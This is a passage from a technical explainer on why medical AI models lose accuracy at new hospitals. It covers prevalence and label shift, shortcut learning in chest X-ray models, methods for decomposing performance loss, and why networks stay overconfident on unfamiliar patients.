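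1. Compare the model's output probabilities in the two sets. Separately, compare the images themselves, after a second network has turned each one into a list of numbers. This network learned from images without labels, so its numbers describe the whole image and not just signs of the disease. If neither comparison shows a difference beyond chance, stop.
2. Estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs.
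3. Resample the reference set so that it has this prevalence.
4. Compare the images again. If the difference has gone, attribute the shift to prevalence.
5. If a difference remains, the images have changed. Now compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, prevalence has changed as well.

Both comparisons are necessary because they detect different shifts. Comparing the outputs was better for detecting changes in prevalence, but it detected a changed mix of mammography scanners in only 25% of trials with 250 examinations. Comparing the images detected that change in at least 80%, provided the second network had some training. Comparing the outputs detected a change in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients in fewer than 5% of trials.

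The estimate in step 2 relies on the disease looking the same in both places. If the images have changed as well, the estimate and the conclusion drawn from it may be wrong. The method also cannot detect concept shift, because no analysis of images alone can show that the same image now goes with a different diagnosis.

### A diagnosis defined or recorded differently

A different definition of the disease can by itself lower a model's score, as the sepsis example showed. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* isolates this effect by changing which patients from one hospital trust in Leeds count as positive, for example by counting other kinds of pneumonia along with COVID-19. The X-rays stay the same, so any change in a model's score comes from the definition.

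Labels can also be wrong by any definition. Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists review 120 images from the Stanford dataset and 120 from the Boston one, with equal numbers for each label. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in either dataset. For pneumonia, agreement ranged from 15% to 45%. Some of the disagreement reflects how hard X-rays are to read, since the two radiologists differed on whether the label was right for about a fifth of the images. The labelling software was probably the bigger problem. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 of the Stanford images, and the original written report supported the radiologist on 64 of them.

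Models that use medical records depend on diagnostic codes, which hospitals enter largely for billing. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), from the research group CLAI at Massachusetts General Hospital, describes how the meaning of a code changes between health systems. In the paper's example, one patient receives a dementia code after brain imaging, a specialist's assessment and memory tests, and another receives the same code during a rushed emergency visit. The group calls this loss of information *diagnostic signal decay*.

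The group measured it using hospital claims to Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, from more than 3,000 counties in 2016–2018. Codes for unspecified dementia appeared in over 75% of dementia hospitalisations. Patients' codes tended to change over successive stays from a specific disease, such as Alzheimer's, to unspecified dementia. Coding differed more from the national pattern in counties with more rural residents, more patients on low incomes and more Black or Hispanic patients with dementia.

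These coding differences can cause two problems. A model that takes the code as an input treats the two patients in the example alike. If the code is the reference diagnosis, a test at the new hospital partly measures how well the model predicts local coding habits. Claims data show which codes hospitals used but not which patients had dementia, so the study shows that coding varies but not how much this lowers accuracy.

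CLAI also proposes a correction. Its Signal Fidelity Index (SFI) averages six measures of a patient's record, such as how specific the codes are, whether they stay consistent between visits and whether the patient's medicines match them. The predicted risk $\hat{y}$ then goes up or down according to how the patient's score compares with a reference average:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{adjusted}} = \hat{y}\left[1 + \alpha\,\frac{\text{SFI} - \text{SFI}_{\text{ref}}}{\text{SFI}_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

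Developers choose the strength $\alpha$ once, using labelled data. For dementia the best value was 2.5. With a reference score of 0.6, a predicted risk of 40% becomes 15% for a patient whose record scores 0.45, and 65% for one whose record scores 0.75. (A prediction of 70% would become 114% for the second patient, so the formula needs a cap.)

The adjustment improved AUROC for all six conditions that CLAI tried, but the records were synthetic, and the group calls validation at several real sites the critical next step. Lowering the prediction for everyone with a poor record is also risky, because dementia often goes undiagnosed in patients who see few specialists, and their records will score badly.

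### Shortcuts

A model can be accurate at the hospitals whose data it was trained on because it relies on a shortcut unrelated to the disease. Zech and colleagues demonstrated this with a pneumonia model trained on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network.

The home result was itself misleading. AUROC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone. The pooled figure was higher than both because pneumonia was almost thirty times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, so a model could raise its AUROC considerably just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-ray and gave every patient their hospital's average rate had an AUROC of 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites.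 The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

This was still only circumstantial evidence that the pneumonia model used the hospital as a clue. To test whether it did, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

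| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but it did no better at Indiana. It is less certain that accuracy at Indiana fell, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

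Developers of early COVID-19 models often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model from 408 positive images, collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative NIH images. The model's predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

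The researchers then tested other explanations. Simpler networks lost as much accuracy, so the model's size did not explain the drop. The positive images from publications probably showed clearer disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests, so the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. The gap in accuracy remained.

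Swapping the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray gave more direct evidence. In one pair, the swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. When the researchers swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, at most four swaps had a larger effect.

External validation does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a model that relied on either might keep its accuracy in a new hospital. Zech and colleagues mention a more troubling example, in which a model can learn to detect the chest tube that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. The model would do well on any hospital's past records but miss new patients who don't have a tube yet.

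Some checks examine the data and don't need a finished model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks separates positive from negative cases better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, contained both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three collections curated by medical professionals contained neither.

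### Estimating the effect of shortcuts without outside data

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, tried to predict from the home data alone how far a model's accuracy would fall elsewhere. They destroyed the medical content of each case and tested what a model could still learn.

They first train and test a model in the usual way. Then they train a second copy on shuffled data, with the pixels of each X-ray, the time points of each heart trace or the words and letters of each note in random order. A shuffled X-ray has no lungs or heart, but it has the same number of bright and dark pixels as before. If the copy still predicts the diagnosis, it must be using something like overall brightness, which often depends on the scanner. The estimate of AUROC elsewhere removes whatever the shuffled copy achieved beyond guessing:

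$$\text{estimate} = \text{home AUROC} - \text{shuffled AUROC} + 0.5.$$

For a model that detects interstitial lung disease, a group of diseases that scar the lungs, on CT scans, home AUROC was 0.95 and shuffled AUROC was 0.85. The estimate was therefore 0.60, and the true result on scans from another department was 0.66. The study covered 13 datasets and 207,487 patients. These are seven of its eleven comparisons, with small mismatches from rounding:

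| Task | Home | Shuffled | Estimate | Actual result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, Boston to Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-ray, Stanford to Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 on chest X-ray | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Interstitial lung disease on CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart disease on ECG | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Abnormal lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
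| Readmission, from discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Ong Ly and colleagues report that home results overstated performance elsewhere by 20% on average, and that their estimate came within 4%. These percentages are AUROC differences of 0.20 and 0.04. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in the 4% average. If the eleven comparisons are weighted equally and the direction of each error is ignored, the estimate was off by an average of about 0.05 and the home result by 0.17.

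That is a large improvement, but the test was not very demanding, because every external AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.77. Guessing 0.70 each time would have been off by only 0.06 on average, although nobody could have known in advance to guess 0.70. In the three comparisons where the true loss was 0.05 or less, the correction did not help.

The evidence that shortcuts exist is stronger than the evidence that the formula is precise. When the researchers tested the shuffled models on shuffled data from the other hospitals, the average AUROC was only 0.52, so almost everything these models had learned was specific to the home data.

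The method assumes that shuffling removes all the useful medical information, but with the ECGs it probably counted a real sign of disease as a shortcut. Thickened heart muscle tends to raise the voltages on an ECG, and shuffling the time points doesn't change those voltages. The method can also miss a shortcut that depends on the arrangement of the image, such as a patient's position, because shuffling removes it. The estimate is therefore not a lower limit on performance elsewhere.

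### Equipment, unfamiliar disease and small numbers

New equipment can make a model less accurate even if the model uses no shortcuts, because real signs of disease look different in the new images. But equipment also creates shortcuts, even inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%, against 33% in the emergency department), so the type of machine was a clue to the diagnosis.

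The clearest way to test whether equipment lowers accuracy is to examine the same patients with both devices. Suppose the general clinic photographs 200 patients with its own camera and with the type used at the referral clinic. The diagnostic model is right for 25 patients only with the referral clinic's type of camera, and for 5 only with the general clinic's. With the general clinic's camera, it therefore gives 20 fewer correct answers out of 200, a drop of 10 percentage points. Age, skin type and diagnosis cannot explain the difference, because the patients are the same.

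Accuracy can fall because the disease looks different in the new patients, and a better camera will not fix that. Melanoma in dark-skinned people, for example, occurs more often on the palms, on the soles or under the nails. A model trained mostly on melanomas of the back and legs may miss these whatever the colour of the surrounding skin. The clinic can check by comparing the model's sensitivity between skin types for melanomas on the same part of the body. If the gap disappears, the mix of melanomas explains it. If it persists, the clinic should look at skin colour, image quality and the number of training examples.

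A group's rarity in the training data may not fully explain why a model is less accurate for that group. Rafferty and Rajan found lower accuracy in several small age groups. Patients under 40 made up 6% of the Spanish X-ray dataset, and a model trained and tested on that dataset had an AUROC of 0.682 for them, compared with 0.966 for patients aged 40 to 64. But patients over 65 were the largest group, at 63%, and their AUROC was only 0.824. Women were a slight majority, yet the model did worse on them than on men (0.913 against 0.958). Something besides group size must contribute, such as older patients having several illnesses at once. Only retraining with more cases from the group can show how much its size matters.

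Underspecification means that several rules fit the training data equally well, so the model could learn any of them. Suppose that nearly all melanomas at the referral clinic have both an irregular border and uneven colour. One copy of the model may learn to rely on the border and another on the colour, and both will be equally accurate there. If the general clinic sees early melanomas with irregular borders but even colour, the copy that relies on colour will miss them, and no one could have predicted this from the referral clinic's results.

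Rafferty and Rajan's results fit this pattern. Three networks trained on the Boston X-rays had AUROCs of 0.873, 0.872 and 0.875 on Boston images, and 0.841, 0.860 and 0.485 on the Spanish images. The shortage of Spanish images with a collapsed lung cannot account for the third network's low score there, because that finding can change the average AUROC by at most 0.17. However, the three networks differ in design, so a cleaner test would retrain one design many times.

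Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, used a related check. Their COVID-19 model had an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a longer period. To investigate the drop, they re-split the original data 200 times and retrained the model each time. If the results of such a test vary by as much as the drop in performance, chance in the choice of training cases is enough to explain it, and the hospital need not look for a difference between the patients.

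### Dividing a loss among several causes

Real losses usually have more than one cause, and a hospital with labelled cases from both populations can estimate how much each contributed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the loss into three parts. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average error on training-population patients with input $x$, and $R_Q(x)$ its error on target patients with the same input. The two can only be compared for inputs that occur in both populations, so the method builds a shared population $S$ that gives most weight to inputs common in both. The total loss is then

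$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard cases}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{same input, more errors}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{cases rare in training}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the population in its subscript.

For example, suppose skin type is the model's only input. Dark-skinned patients make up 1% of patients at the referral clinic and 40% at the general clinic, and the model is wrong for 30% of them at both. For lighter-skinned patients, its error rate is 10% at the referral clinic and 13% at the general clinic. Overall error therefore rises from 10.2% to 19.8%, a 9.6-point loss of accuracy. Under Cai and colleagues' formula, the shared population is 2.5% dark-skinned, and the three parts of the loss are 0.3, 2.9 and 6.4 points.

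The largest part of the drop comes from patients who are rare in the training data, which suggests collecting more of their cases. Another 2.9 points come from lighter-skinned patients, for whom the model makes more errors at the general clinic even though the recorded input is the same. This suggests checking how the clinic makes its diagnoses. But the calculation uses only skin type, so if the clinic's camera caused the extra errors, they would still be counted in the 2.9 points. With real images, the method trains a classifier to tell the two populations apart and uses its outputs to weight the cases, so the result depends on which features the classifier receives.

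In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) divide the change in a model's loss among any number of causes. They reweight the training cases to calculate what the loss would be if only some of the distributions had changed, and they do this for every combination. They then use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, to give each cause its average contribution over every order in which the changes could occur.

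In the skin example, changing only the mix of patients raises the error by 7.8 points. Changing only the error rate among lighter-skinned patients raises it by 3.0, and changing both raises it by 9.6. The mix adds 7.8 points if it changes first and 6.6 if it changes second. Its share is the average, 7.2 points, and the remaining 2.4 go to the changed error rate. The three-part method gave 6.7 points to the mix and 2.9 to the error rate. Both splits are valid and add up to the same loss. The exact split depends partly on the method, so a hospital should act on large differences between causes and ignore small ones.

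Shapley values also require strong assumptions. The analyst must know which variables influence which, must have measured all of them, and must assume that the causes changed independently. Every kind of target patient must also appear in the training data, because reweighting cannot represent an absent group. The data cannot show which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a change in the outcome that alters the inputs produces the same loss as a change in the inputs that alters the outcome. According to *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), some other methods require shifts to follow a particular structure, and others require a specific statistical model of the outcome.

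The most convincing evidence for such a method is that acting on its results improves the model. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care in the US Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the loss to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data then reduced the loss by 36.6%, and did better than retraining on the two regions' data combined. However, the researchers had removed many older patients from the training data, so they already knew that age was one of the causes, which a hospital would not know.

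### Population, equipment or labelling

When a model fails in another country, differences between the patients may not be the cause. In the chest X-ray results, the NIH-trained network kept nearly all its accuracy in Spain, where 63% of patients were over 65, compared with 12% at the NIH. The Spanish radiologists also wrote their reports in another language, and different software extracted the labels. Yet the same network scored close to chance on images from Stanford, which, like the NIH, is in the United States.

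Differences in labelling software cannot explain every failure either. The Boston and Stanford datasets used the same software, yet all seven networks that Rafferty and Rajan trained on Boston images had AUROCs between 0.498 and 0.582 at Stanford. Ong Ly and colleagues moved a model between the same two datasets and obtained an AUROC of 0.73. The comparison is not exact, because they chose different findings and did not limit themselves to back-to-front X-rays. But the hospitals were the same, so much of the gap must come from how the two teams selected images, prepared them and trained their networks.

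X-ray images contain strong clues to their source. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of the four datasets an X-ray came from, and it was right 98.5% of the time, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Patients' age and sex could not explain this, because all the hospitals treat men and women of every adult age. Scanners, image processing and printed text are more likely explanations. This result proves only that the clues are available, and it takes an experiment like the marker swap or the five training sets to prove that a diagnostic model uses them.

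Real differences between patients are easiest to see inside one hospital, where equipment and labelling vary less. The gaps between age groups in the Spanish data are evidence of such differences, since the images came from a single hospital and the researchers used only those taken with the X-ray beam in one direction. To separate the three causes when comparing hospitals, researchers need to vary one and hold the other two fixed. They can match patients by age, sex and severity, have the same readers label both sets without knowing where each image came from, and compare results on the same type of scanner. If accuracy still falls with all these controls in place, a difference between the patients is the most likely explanation.

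## Why the model stays confident about patients it has hardly seen

Finding out why accuracy fell takes labelled cases, time and often the developer's help. A hospital would need less of all three if the model's confidence dropped whenever a patient was unlike those in its training data. The confidence usually drops too little to be useful, because of how the model computes its output and what training rewards.

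### No output for missing data

Softmax turns the model's scores into probabilities that add up to 100% over the diagnoses on the developer's list. The skin-lesion model has two diagnoses, melanoma and benign. If someone photographs a tattoo, the two probabilities still add up to 100%, because the model has no third output for images unlike its training data. The closest it can come to indicating such an image is 50% for each diagnosis, which a clinician would take to mean a lesion that is hard to classify.

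Training pushes the probabilities away from 0.5. If the correct diagnosis scores 2 points above the other, its probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. A gap of 4 points gives a probability of 0.98 and a loss of 0.018, and a gap of 6 gives 0.998 and 0.0025. Once the model classifies its training cases correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the scores. Developers can limit this, for example by penalising large parameters. But every term in the loss comes from a training case, so the loss doesn't reward low confidence about patients who are not in the data.

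Overconfidence about a rare group also barely raises the model's overall average loss. Suppose the model is 95% confident about each dark-skinned patient in the referral clinic's data but right about only 70% of them. Its average loss on these patients is 0.93. Lowering its confidence to 70%, to match its accuracy, would reduce that to 0.61. Because these patients are only 1% of the data, the overall average would fall by only 0.003.

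*Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) reports that accuracy on skin lesions tended to be higher when more training images had a similar skin tone. People with unusual tones were at risk of lower accuracy even when their broad skin type was well represented, so an audit by skin type can miss them.

### Unfamiliar patients, familiar features

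A typical neural network bases its scores for a new image on features, which are properties that helped to separate the diagnoses during training. It does not check how closely the image resembles its training images. A melanoma on the sole of the foot gets values for border and colour like any other lesion. If those values match those of a common mole, the model will be as confident as it is about common moles. The features may not capture what makes the image unusual, because measuring it would not have helped to separate the diagnoses during training.

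Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in a second network, DenseNet-121, which they trained on Stanford chest X-rays and tested on Boston ones. They used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the output. In 15 of the 18 cases where the network confidently and correctly detected a collapsed lung, the influential part was the upper right of the lungs. The researchers suggest that the network learned this from Stanford patients whose lungs collapsed after doctors inserted a catheter on the right side. All eight of its confident false alarms showed the same pattern. The other network, ResNet-50, drew on both lungs and gave four confident false alarms. The numbers are small, and Grad-CAM can only suggest what a network relies on.

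### The ReLU theorem

For inputs very far from the training data, there is a mathematical proof that many networks become overconfident. It applies to ReLU networks, whose units each add up weighted inputs and pass on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. They prove that for almost every $x$ there is one diagnosis $k$ whose probability approaches certainty:

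$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1,$$

where $f_k$ is the score for diagnosis $k$. The proof runs as follows:

1. While no unit switches between zero and a positive value, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, $f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$. Each pattern of switched-on units has its own formula, which holds in one region of the space of possible inputs. The number of units is finite, so the number of regions is finite too. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.
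2. As $\alpha$ grows, the input moves outwards along a straight line. It can't leave a region and come back, because convexity would put the whole stretch in between inside that region. With finitely many regions to pass through, it must eventually enter one and stay there.
3. In that last region, let $k$ be the diagnosis with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over any other diagnosis $j$ is $\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$. The first part grows without limit and the second stays fixed, so the lead becomes infinite and the probability goes to 1.

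The theorem requires that no two diagnoses have identical weights $v$ in the same region, because one's lead over the other would stop growing. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network.

For example, if the fixed part is zero, a lead of 2 points gives a probability of 0.88. Tripling the input triples the lead to 6 and raises the probability to 0.998, although the model has learned nothing new about such patients. When the researchers scaled up images of random noise, the networks' confidence always reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

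*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proved a similar result for a single measurement that grows while the others stay the same. A unit error can cause this in a hospital. A blood glucose value in milligrams per decilitre is 18 times the value in millimoles per litre. If the model expects millimoles per litre and someone enters milligrams per decilitre, a glucose value that should add 1 point to the lead of one diagnosis may add 18, which is enough on its own to give that diagnosis a probability above 99.9999%.

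Some other designs avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, scores depend on the distance to stored training cases and fade to zero far from all of them, so every diagnosis ends up equally likely. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, keeps the scores within limits, so no probability can get arbitrarily close to 1. The limit can still be high, since a lead of 6 points already gives 99.8% confidence. The paper proposes adding a "none of these" class whose score depends on the squares of the network's features and therefore outgrows the other scores far from the data.

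### From distant inputs to nearby patients

The model is probably confident about a dark-skinned patient or an 85-year-old because they share most of their features with familiar patients. This applies whether the training data contains no one like them (near-OOD) or only a few (underrepresented). The theorem does not explain this confidence by itself, because it describes inputs that grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, and a photograph of dark skin is not a multiple of a photograph of light skin. The theorem also does not give a distance at which confidence must start to rise, so confidence could fall at first.

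Hein and colleagues trained a network to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 0.95 on new photographs of the same ten kinds, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on photographs of other objects. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images, but not by enough to separate them from the familiar kinds. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the photographs of the ten kinds would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers and 72% of the other objects.

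The researchers then trained the network to return low confidence on images of noise. Its average confidence dropped to 0.26 on house numbers, but stayed at 0.76 on the other objects, which were more similar to the training images. Patients from a group missing from the training data are usually similar to the patients in it, so this remedy may not lower a diagnostic model's confidence on them.

### Ambiguous cases and missing data

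A model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Some lesions look the same whether or not they are melanomas, and training on more photographs would not help the model tell them apart. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. The uncertainty is epistemic when the model was trained on too few similar lesions, and in that case more photographs would help. The distinction matters to a clinic because an ambiguous lesion calls for a biopsy, whereas a lack of training data is a reason not to rely on the model for that kind of patient.

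A single probability can't separate the two, but several versions of a model can. Suppose a developer trains $K$ copies, and copy $i$ gives melanoma a probability $p_i$. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for a probability of 50%. The entropy of the average prediction then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_i p_i\Big)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{ambiguity}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

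The last term, $I$, is called mutual information. It is large when each copy makes a confident prediction but the predictions conflict, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

| Melanoma probability from the copies | Average | Total | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half give 95%, half give 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
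| All give 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average, so only the disagreement among the copies shows that they are different problems. The third row is the dangerous one because it could be either an easy melanoma or an unfamiliar lesion about which every copy makes the same mistake.

### What temperature scaling can correct

Temperature scaling is a common repair for miscalibrated confidence. Before applying softmax, the developer divides every score by a single number, the temperature $T$:

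$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k/T}}{\sum_r e^{f_r/T}}.$$

The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled cases held back from training. If the model was overconfident on those cases, $T$ is above 1. With $T = 2$, a lead of 2 points shrinks to 1 and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. If the model was underconfident, $T$ is below 1. With $T = 0.8$, the same lead grows to 2.5 and the probability rises to 0.92.

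Temperature scaling applies the same $T$ to every patient, so it can correct overconfidence on average but can't pick out an unfamiliar patient. In a model with two diagnoses, it doesn't change how patients rank by confidence. The ReLU theorem also still applies, because at a higher temperature an input only has to be further out to reach the same confidence.

The choice of $T$ also reflects the hospital that supplied the labelled cases. Zhang and colleagues chose temperatures for their two networks and two diagnoses on Stanford images, and all four came out between 0.75 and 0.82. They then applied them to the Boston images:

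| Network and diagnosis | ECE in Boston, before → after | Confidence when wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, collapsed lung | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.833 → 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, fluid around the lung | 0.181 → 0.181 | 0.721 → 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121, collapsed lung | 0.049 → 0.046 | 0.791 → 0.819 |
| DenseNet-121, fluid around the lung | 0.100 → 0.105 | 0.702 → 0.741 |

The rise in the last column is less surprising than it may look, because a temperature below 1 makes every answer more confident, whether right or wrong. The problem with the method is that the hospital would have accepted that rise without getting better calibration. The temperatures were also based on only 202 images.

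These networks were underconfident on their original population, contrary to the common view that neural networks are always overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports the same for newer networks tested on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.094 due to underconfidence. Temperature scaling cut this error to 0.016.

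They then tested the networks on altered or newly collected photographs. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in every network. On a newly collected set, the older networks, which were already overconfident, became worse calibrated, and their expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer networks had started out underconfident, so the shift partly cancelled their underconfidence and their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence that had offset the shift. On the two most severe levels of image corruption, a network called EVA had an ECE 0.018 and 0.034 higher with scaling than without it.

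A hospital can't count on its model to have this advantage. When Hekler and colleagues trained the same kinds of network on four sets of medical images, including X-rays and magnified skin images, the older and newer generations no longer differed in the same way. Convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns, were better calibrated than transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another, regardless of generation.

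### Dropout and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles are two ways to produce the multiple predictions needed to measure disagreement. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not depend too much on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network perhaps 50 times, with different units switched off each time. The spread of the 50 predictions is the measure of uncertainty.

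An ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately from different random starting points. The separate training runs take more computation, but the networks can learn quite different rules, whereas Monte Carlo dropout tends to produce small variations on one rule.

Both methods show uncertainty when the versions of the model disagree. For example, some copies of the skin model rely on a lesion's border and others on its colour. The members of an ensemble containing both kinds will disagree about an early melanoma with an irregular border and even colour, so a clinician can see that something is wrong.

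The members of an ensemble will not disagree about a mistake they all learned from the same data. Every member learns from the same few photographs of dark-skinned patients, so every member may learn to treat dark skin as a sign of lower melanoma risk. Similarly, if a hospital's metal marker predicts pneumonia in the training data, ten networks can all learn to use it. Giving each member a different random sample of the same patients won't help much, because the marker predicts pneumonia in every sample.

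Ulmer and Cinà extended the ReLU theorem to both methods. As one measurement grows, the usual measures of uncertainty, including entropy and disagreement, settle at fixed values, however strange the input becomes. Disagreement settles at its maximum of 1 if half of an ensemble's members become certain of melanoma and half of a benign lesion, but at 0 if they all become certain of the same diagnosis. An ensemble can therefore flag a strange input, but nothing guarantees that its members will be diverse enough to do so.

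### Intensive-care patients left out of training

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested these methods on data from real patients, predicting from the first 48 hours in intensive care whether a patient would die in hospital. They used 21,139 stays at one Boston hospital (from the MIMIC-III dataset) and 38,072 stays at many US hospitals (from the eICU dataset). About 13% of the patients died. The researchers computed 588 features from 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure. The features included the average and the highest value over different parts of the 48 hours.

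They trained a logistic regression, an ordinary neural network, a version of that network with recalibrated confidence, a network with Monte Carlo dropout and three kinds of ensemble. They also trained a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each parameter. Most models predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, but the Bayesian network reached only about 0.6.

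The first experiment imitated corrupted data. The researchers picked 100 features at random and, one feature at a time, multiplied its value by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record. They then measured a second AUROC, the chance that a corrupted record gets a higher uncertainty than a normal one. For most models, this fell as the corruption grew, to well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. These models were more certain about impossible values than about real ones, as expected from the theorem. Among the models that predict deaths, only the Bayesian network and the "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, did not show this trend.

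The second experiment is closer to the problem of a new population. The researchers retrained the models without one group of patients, then checked whether the models were less certain about that group than about everyone else. They did this for newborns, Black and white patients, men and women, planned and emergency admissions, and several diagnoses such as kidney failure and epilepsy. The models were less certain about newborns, but not about any of the other missing groups.

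The third experiment treated one whole dataset as unfamiliar to models trained on the other. A plot showed almost no overlap between the two sets of patients, yet most models failed to flag the other dataset's patients as unfamiliar. A few did well when trained on one dataset but failed when trained on the other, so a hospital could not have relied on them.

Simpler methods that model only the inputs, without predicting death, did better on the corrupted records and on the switch between datasets, but they also missed most of the patient groups.

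#### Does a similar group need a warning?

A defender of the models could answer that they were right to stay confident. If women in intensive care have much the same measurements as men, and the measurements mean the same thing, a model trained on men should work for women without any warning. The results allow a test of this reply, because the researchers also measured how well the models predicted deaths in each missing group. These are the Boston results for the ordinary neural network, whose AUROC was 0.85 with no group left out:

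| Group left out of training | Features that differ from other patients' | AUROC for deaths in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Planned admissions | 64% | 0.88 |
| Men | 30% | 0.85 |
| Black patients | 51% | 0.84 |
| Thyroid disorders | 39% | 0.81 |
| Kidney failure | 57% | 0.78 |
| Emergency admissions | 59% | 0.74 |
| Newborns | 70% | 0.35 |

The reply holds for some groups. The network ranked men, Black patients and planned admissions about as well as if they had been in the training data, so by this measure a warning about them would have been a false alarm. It also did far worse than guessing on newborns, the only group the models flagged as unfamiliar.

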